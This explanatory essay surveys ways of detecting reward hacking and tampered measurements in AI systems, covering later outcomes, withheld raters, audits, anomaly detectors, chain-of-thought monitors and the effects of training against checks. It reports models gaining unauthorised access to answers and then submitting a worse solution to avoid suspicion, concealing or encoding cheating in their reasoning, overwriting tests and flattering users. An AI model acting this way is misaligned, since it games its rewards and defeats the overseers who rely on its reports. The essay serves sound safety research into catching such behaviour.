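A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings is trained in the same setting where it is used, and so is a robot trained in the factory where it works, so neither has a second setting for a transfer test. Their developers can still compare the score with evidence not used in training, deliberately change the surroundings, or examine how the system produces its results. Some of these checks catch exploits that a transfer test would miss.

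### Results that arrive later

Suppose a camera judges a robot that fits wheels to chairs. A chair with a loose wheel may look finished to the camera, but it will wobble when somebody sits on it. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) describes this principle with a causal model in which a false measurement changes only the reading, not the true state or anything that follows from it, whereas a fault in the process itself can spread to later events.

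Customers' complaints can therefore show how many wheels the robot really attached. If 1 percent of customers complain about a sound chair and 80 percent about one with a loose wheel, and a is the share of sound chairs, the complaint rate is

0.01a + 0.8(1 − a).

If 98 percent of the chairs are sound, as the camera indicates, about 2.6 percent of customers should complain. A rate of 16.8 percent would mean that only 80 percent were sound. People can therefore discover from complaints that the robot is fooling the camera, even if they don't know how.

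The main drawback is delay. Cursor can release hundreds of versions of Composer before anyone finds a security hole in one of its edits. The company could still keep a random sample of edits and inspect them six months later. The results would come too late to correct the version that wrote the edits, but they would show whether the reward was favouring code that lasted.

Later outcomes also don't reveal harm that nobody traces to its source, such as when a reader goes on believing an invented statistic. Some outcomes have so many causes that it is hard to tell how much the system contributed.

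Users' written responses can be more informative than their ratings. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' responses to a model, in order to detect and diagnose misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. This might have helped with GPT-4o, whose users wrote complaints about its flattery while its ratings looked good. The method can't help when users are pleased with a bad answer.

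### Ratings that never reach training

A company can set aside a random group of users and never train on their feedback. Most simply, it can use this group to check the reward model that predicts users' judgements. If the reward model scores a new version of the AI higher than the old one but the group doesn't prefer it, the new version has probably learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Meta noticed a similar disagreement between two reward models when it tested version 12 of its character chatbot.

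The comparison doesn't need many people. If about 60 percent of ratings are positive and each of two groups supplies 10,000 independent ratings, chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 percentage points. It would be very unlikely to produce a gap of three points.

Withholding a group's ratings is not enough if the system may have changed its users, because people in that group use the same product as everyone else. The company would have to keep some users on an old version, then let them try the new one briefly. If a news feed has made its regular readers more predictable, it should predict the readers kept on the old version less well. This is in effect a transfer test on a fresh audience, and a company can run it without deploying the product anywhere else.

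However, a new group of users can share the weaknesses of the group the model was trained on. The people who tried GPT-4o's update in A/B tests also liked being flattered. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. A randomly withheld group would contain about the same share, and they would rate the advice just as highly. To expose these exploits, the company has to ask users a different question, such as whether the advice still seems good a month later, or have someone else judge the answers.

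### What experts find

Experts can take longer than users and look for faults that users wouldn't recognise. They can't read everything, so it matters which cases they see. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is but may miss a rare one. A sample of the highest-scoring cases is more likely to contain exploits, which is why Singh and colleagues asked people about the images that their robot's classifier rated highest.

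A capable model might avoid producing suspiciously high scores. Højmark and colleagues relate a case from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Feldt found the flaw in his aircraft simulator because the scores were too good to believe, and this model's submission would have passed that check.

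Using a system for real work before its release can reveal faults that prepared tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had learned.

Formal audits have a mixed record. Researchers can measure auditors' skill with an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and see whether the auditors find it. In a critique of the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research points out that auditors failed to catch a planted fault in a model of similar ability in the games cited to support the assessment. It also argues that a misaligned model would make the assessment less reliable, which is when an audit matters most. The same problems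 affect other developers' assessments, often more seriously.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

If nobody plans to move a robot, its owners can still move the camera, change the lamp, or rearrange the parts on the bench. A coding agent's owners can rename the files it works on. These changes should not matter to the task, as in Thompson's plan to evolve circuits on several chips.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with radiation detectors, which somebody might secretly alter to give false readings. Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, build on a method that sets a detector's controls to a series of random values and records the output at each setting. These outputs form a signature of the untampered detector, and later outputs that don't match it suggest something has changed.

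In the original method, inspectors could not create a new trusted signature once the detector had left their custody, so they couldn't add tests at new settings. The researchers therefore extended the method to compare several detectors. They had to plot the mismatch between detectors against each setting to see the tampering. Looking for a large mismatch was not enough, because the differences between detectors vary with the settings.

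A factory could copy this approach by changing a few conditions each night and comparing the results with those of a second robot trained elsewhere. If an exploit depends on one of 20 conditions and the engineers change five at random each night, it has a 75 percent chance of escaping on any one night. The chance that it escapes for ten nights is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%.

The condition has to be on the list, and somebody has to compare the score with an earlier one before training adapts to the change.

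Honest solutions can also do worse under this test, as Thompson's tone discriminator did when he warmed the chip. Exploits that work under all the varied conditions will pass it. For example, a chatbot that flatters people will flatter them in any office. Training under the varied conditions can even favour general exploits, as van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts.

### A diamond that only appears to be safe

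Checks on outcomes depend on measurements, and a capable system might interfere with those too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's locks and machines. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people.

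Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted videos for these plans could look identical.

More cameras would make this harder, and the researchers recommend many independent sensors. But they expect that a sufficiently capable system might get around all of them. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

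One proposal is to use the information already inside the prediction program. To predict correctly that a picture will block the camera, the program must in some sense represent the picture. If people could train a second program, called a reporter, to read that information and answer questions honestly, they could ask it whether the diamond was still there and reject any plan for which the answer was no.

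People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those. A *direct translator* converts the prediction program's information about the diamond into plain language. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened, and differ when a plan fools people.

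When people mislabel training questions, their mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If they label 20 of 10,000 questions incorrectly, a perfect human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and outscores a perfect direct translator, whose correct answers to those questions are marked wrong. Even with no mistakes, the two earn the same score, and nobody knows which one training would produce.

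Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject an idea if they find a single plausible counterexample. Such a counterexample doesn't show that simple methods would fail on most real systems.

### Can a program detect tampered measurements?

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into four practical tests. Each includes a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted set of harder cases. In some of the harder cases, every measurement is positive although the desired outcome did not happen. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without seeing the true answers for the untrusted set.

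One test puts the diamond in a short computer program. The vault is a list, and pieces of code written for a "robber" and a "protector" change it. Three measurements check how shiny the shiniest item in the vault is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a hard rock remains in the vault and the protector has altered the code behind the shine and description measurements.

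The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal activity. One technique uses cases where some measurements are positive and others negative, often because an attempt at tampering only partly succeeded. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise the internal activity that goes with these inconsistent cases. A case where every measurement is positive is suspicious if the internal activity resembles that of the inconsistent cases.

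| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques clearly beat simple methods |
| Stories about an AI system that must make a profit and may deceive its auditors | The technique based on inconsistent measurements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten according to complicated rules | The same technique beat simple methods, but fell well short of a classifier trained on the true answers |
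| Programs that pass their tests but may be wrong | No technique was much better than simple methods |

Techniques did best on the diamond test, which the researchers consider the least realistic, and worst on the program test, which they consider closest to a problem developers will soon face. The program test contains no clumsy attempts for a detector to learn from. The researchers also built the fake successes themselves, and no AI system had learned to produce them.

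Later work has looked more broadly for *mechanistic anomalies*, cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal process. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed using this approach to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the camera.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". They trained anomaly detectors on only easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among harder questions that used new names.

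The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best kind of detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, but it saw the unlabelled test cases in advance, which a developer trying to catch an exploit the first time it occurs could not do. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but not yet when a miss would be serious.

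Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much stronger results with a different method. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its performance on each example changes. If two examples rely on the same internal mechanisms, performance on both should rise and fall together. If performance on a new example doesn't vary with performance on any of the trusted examples, the model is probably handling the new one differently.

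Most of the tests used backdoors, which are hidden responses to a planted trigger. In language models, the method scored 0.98 or higher on the same scale for several types of backdoor, even when the model was trained to disguise its internal activity. But Keenan and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to stay separate from ordinary behaviour to remain unnoticed, and this separation helps to expose it. An exploit that a chatbot uses in most conversations, such as flattery, is part of its ordinary behaviour. If the trusted examples also contain flattery, the detector will treat it as normal.

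Even a good detector produces many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest outputs, and that one output in 1,000 is an exploit. Among 100,000 outputs, it will flag 90 exploits and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are real. The detector is still useful for choosing what experts should read, because they will find about 18 times as many exploits among the flagged outputs as in a random sample of the same size.

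The general problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out is still unsolved. The Alignment Research Center now tries to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their outputs, which it sees as a way to solve that problem. With such an explanation, developers might predict that a model will tell the truth only while it believes it is in training, without having to test it in another setting. *Returning to ARC*, by the centre's executive director, puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers at about 10 percent.

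### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. If a model writes that it will overwrite the tests because the task is too hard, a second model reading the chain of thought can flag the exploit, even if the finished program looks good and earns full marks.

Bowen Baker and colleagues tested this method in 2025. Monitors detected more reward hacking in coding tasks when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026). Baker's team then trained models against such a monitor, which encouraged the models to conceal their cheating. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the result as reward hacking with harmless-looking reasoning.

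Later studies have found other ways that written reasoning can become less informative. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, penalising particular words led models to encode their reasoning. Models trained only on documents that described a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their written reasoning. But models find it hard to evade a monitor on tasks they can't do without writing out the steps. Most leading models can be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly.

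A flawed reward can also make a model's reasoning less useful for exposing exploits. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards cheated in at least 59 percent of attempts at coding tasks, and in at least 93 percent on two other kinds of task. Models in the control group cheated about 5 percent of the time on average. A monitor that read the reasoning missed most of the cheating. Some reasoning looked compliant, and some shrank to short phrases that revealed nothing. The monitor did better when a model kept writing at length and drafted its solution in its reasoning.

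A model can also cheat without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 on tasks designed to reveal an interest in the grader. The models discussed the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of attempts, therefore, they took such an action without writing about the grader in their reasoning. Monitoring a model's internal activity can catch some of these cases. One such monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

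### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues' main method, which doesn't rely on what a model writes, was to change what copies of the model believed about the grader. They did this because a model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

The test of whether o3 would break a promise used this method. The researchers also applied it to choices of code style where neither option was better, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy learned, from invented documents, that the grader preferred one style and users preferred the other, and a second copy learned the reverse.

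The documents have to describe both the users' preference and the grader's. In early experiments that described only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style. It adopted that style because it decided the leaders would want to follow the law. A model that cares only about users might likewise follow the grader's preference because it infers that users share it. Documents that say the two preferences conflict rule out this explanation.

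The researchers measured the difference between the two copies as

Δ = log [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log [R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ is how often a copy shows a behaviour when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. A value above zero means that the model sides with the grader. In the promise test, Δ was about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late in training. Believing that the grader rewarded completing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

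The results for coding style included a control. Over o3's training, Δ rose for every comparison that involved the grader, but it changed little for comparisons between users and either OpenAI's leaders or European law. If later versions had only become better at absorbing documents, Δ should have changed for all the comparisons.

The method also worked on models that other people had trained. Redwood Research supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the one that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the method detected a general tendency to follow the grader's preferences rather than the specific habit of editing tests.

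A low result is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The evidence for growth during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. More capable models may also detect implanted beliefs. The method can't be used on a circuit or a simple robot controller, which has no beliefs about a grader, and it won't find flattery that a model has learned as a habit.

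### Forecasting cheating before a training run

Developers could also try to predict whether a training run will go wrong before they start it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built a small simulator to do this, using records of 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one set of problems, a model could get full marks by writing its own test function to accept any answer. In the other, it could write the answers to the visible examples into its code.

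The simulator represents the language model only by its probabilities of producing a correct solution, a cheat or anything else on each problem. It draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities according to how rewards affected behaviour in earlier runs. Cheating on one problem can raise the chance of cheating on others. Repeating the process gives a range of forecasts for the step at which at least half of all attempts will be cheats.

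Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model, then forecast the results of eight new training plans for a model about seven times as large. The typical forecast missed the step at which cheating took over by 11.3 percent. An estimate based on five real runs of the same plan missed it by 23.5 percent, because the timing varies so much between runs.

How often a model cheated before training did not reliably predict how soon cheating would take over. The number of attempts at each problem mattered too. If a model cheats on one attempt in 500, the chance of at least one cheat is about 3 percent in 16 attempts and 12 percent in 64. Once a cheat earns a high reward, training can make it more common.

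The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with easy problems made cheating come sooner, perhaps because the hard ones were then grouped at the end, when few honest attempts succeeded. The researchers used the simulator to choose four better orders, which delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6 percent in real training. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before cheating took over.

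SimHack can forecast only the kinds of cheating that a detector can already recognise, and only for problems from the same collection as the earlier runs. It would not have helped OpenAI predict that training on ratings would make GPT-4o sycophantic, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Cursor might be able to forecast a known exploit from records of previous versions of Composer, but users' behaviour changes, unlike a fixed set of programming problems.

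### When a check becomes part of the reward

It seems natural to penalise whatever a good check catches. But training then favours any cheating that the check misses. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1 point and a detected one loses 1. A monitor catches 95 percent of plain cheats but only 20 percent of disguised ones. On average, the two kinds earn

plain: 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9
disguised: 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6.

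If 99 percent of cheats are undisguised at first, the monitor catches about 94 percent of all cheating. Training then removes the undisguised cheats and may reinforce the disguised ones. When only disguised cheats remain, the same monitor catches 20 percent. Its catch rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its catch rate afterwards.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong and Engels (2026) studied a small language model that could cheat by overwriting tests. The model learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from were better at suppressing cheating, but the model also evaded them more often.

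Whether a model switches to disguised cheating depends on how well it scores by working honestly. In the invented example, an honest success scores 1 point and a failure scores nothing. A model that honestly solves 90 percent of its problems averages 0.9 points and has no reason to switch. On problems that it solves only 10 percent of the time, disguised cheating averages six times as many points as honest work. This may help explain why Wong and Engels found that including easier problems could reduce cheating. Their finding is compatible with SimHack, which warned against putting all the easy problems first.

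Training against a monitor sometimes works. Wong and Engels used what they had learned to design better monitors for two other tasks, one that rewarded flattery in medical conversations and one that rewarded made-up details in biographies. In some cases, training with these monitors brought the rate of cheating back to its level before training. They could measure that rate because they had built the tasks and knew what counted as cheating. A developer who had only the monitor would see the same drop in alarms whether the model had stopped cheating or was hiding it better.

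Developers can also select for evasion without putting a check into the reward. Suppose they train 100 versions of a model, of which 60 are honest, 30 cheat visibly and 10 cheat in a way that the check misses. If they discard the visible cheats, the share of hidden cheats among the remaining versions rises from 10 to 14 percent. One round of selection does limited damage, but repeatedly adjusting the training until the check stops flagging cheats is more like what happened to Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to pass a test he ran after every mutation.

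An alarm is therefore most useful for finding and repairing the flaw behind it. When Cursor learned that Composer was making broken tool calls to avoid bad scores, it began counting those calls as failures, which removed the incentive. Keeping one measure entirely out of training and checking it rarely also helps, because this gives the training program and the developers little chance to adapt to it.

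The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each check is to expose each of four kinds of exploit, assuming the check has not become part of the reward.

| Check | Relies on one setting | Fools the judge | Tampers with a measurement | Harms only a few users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Only after the setting changes | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Ratings from a withheld group | If the setting is the audience | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
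| Expert audits | Rarely | Often | Often | If experts see those users' cases |
| Deliberate variation | Often | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Detectors of unusual internal activity | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Reading the reasoning | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Changing beliefs about the grader | Rarely | If the model is trying to please its grader | If the model is trying to please its grader | Rarely |
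| Forecasting | If a detector already exists | If a detector already exists | If a detector already exists | If a detector already exists |
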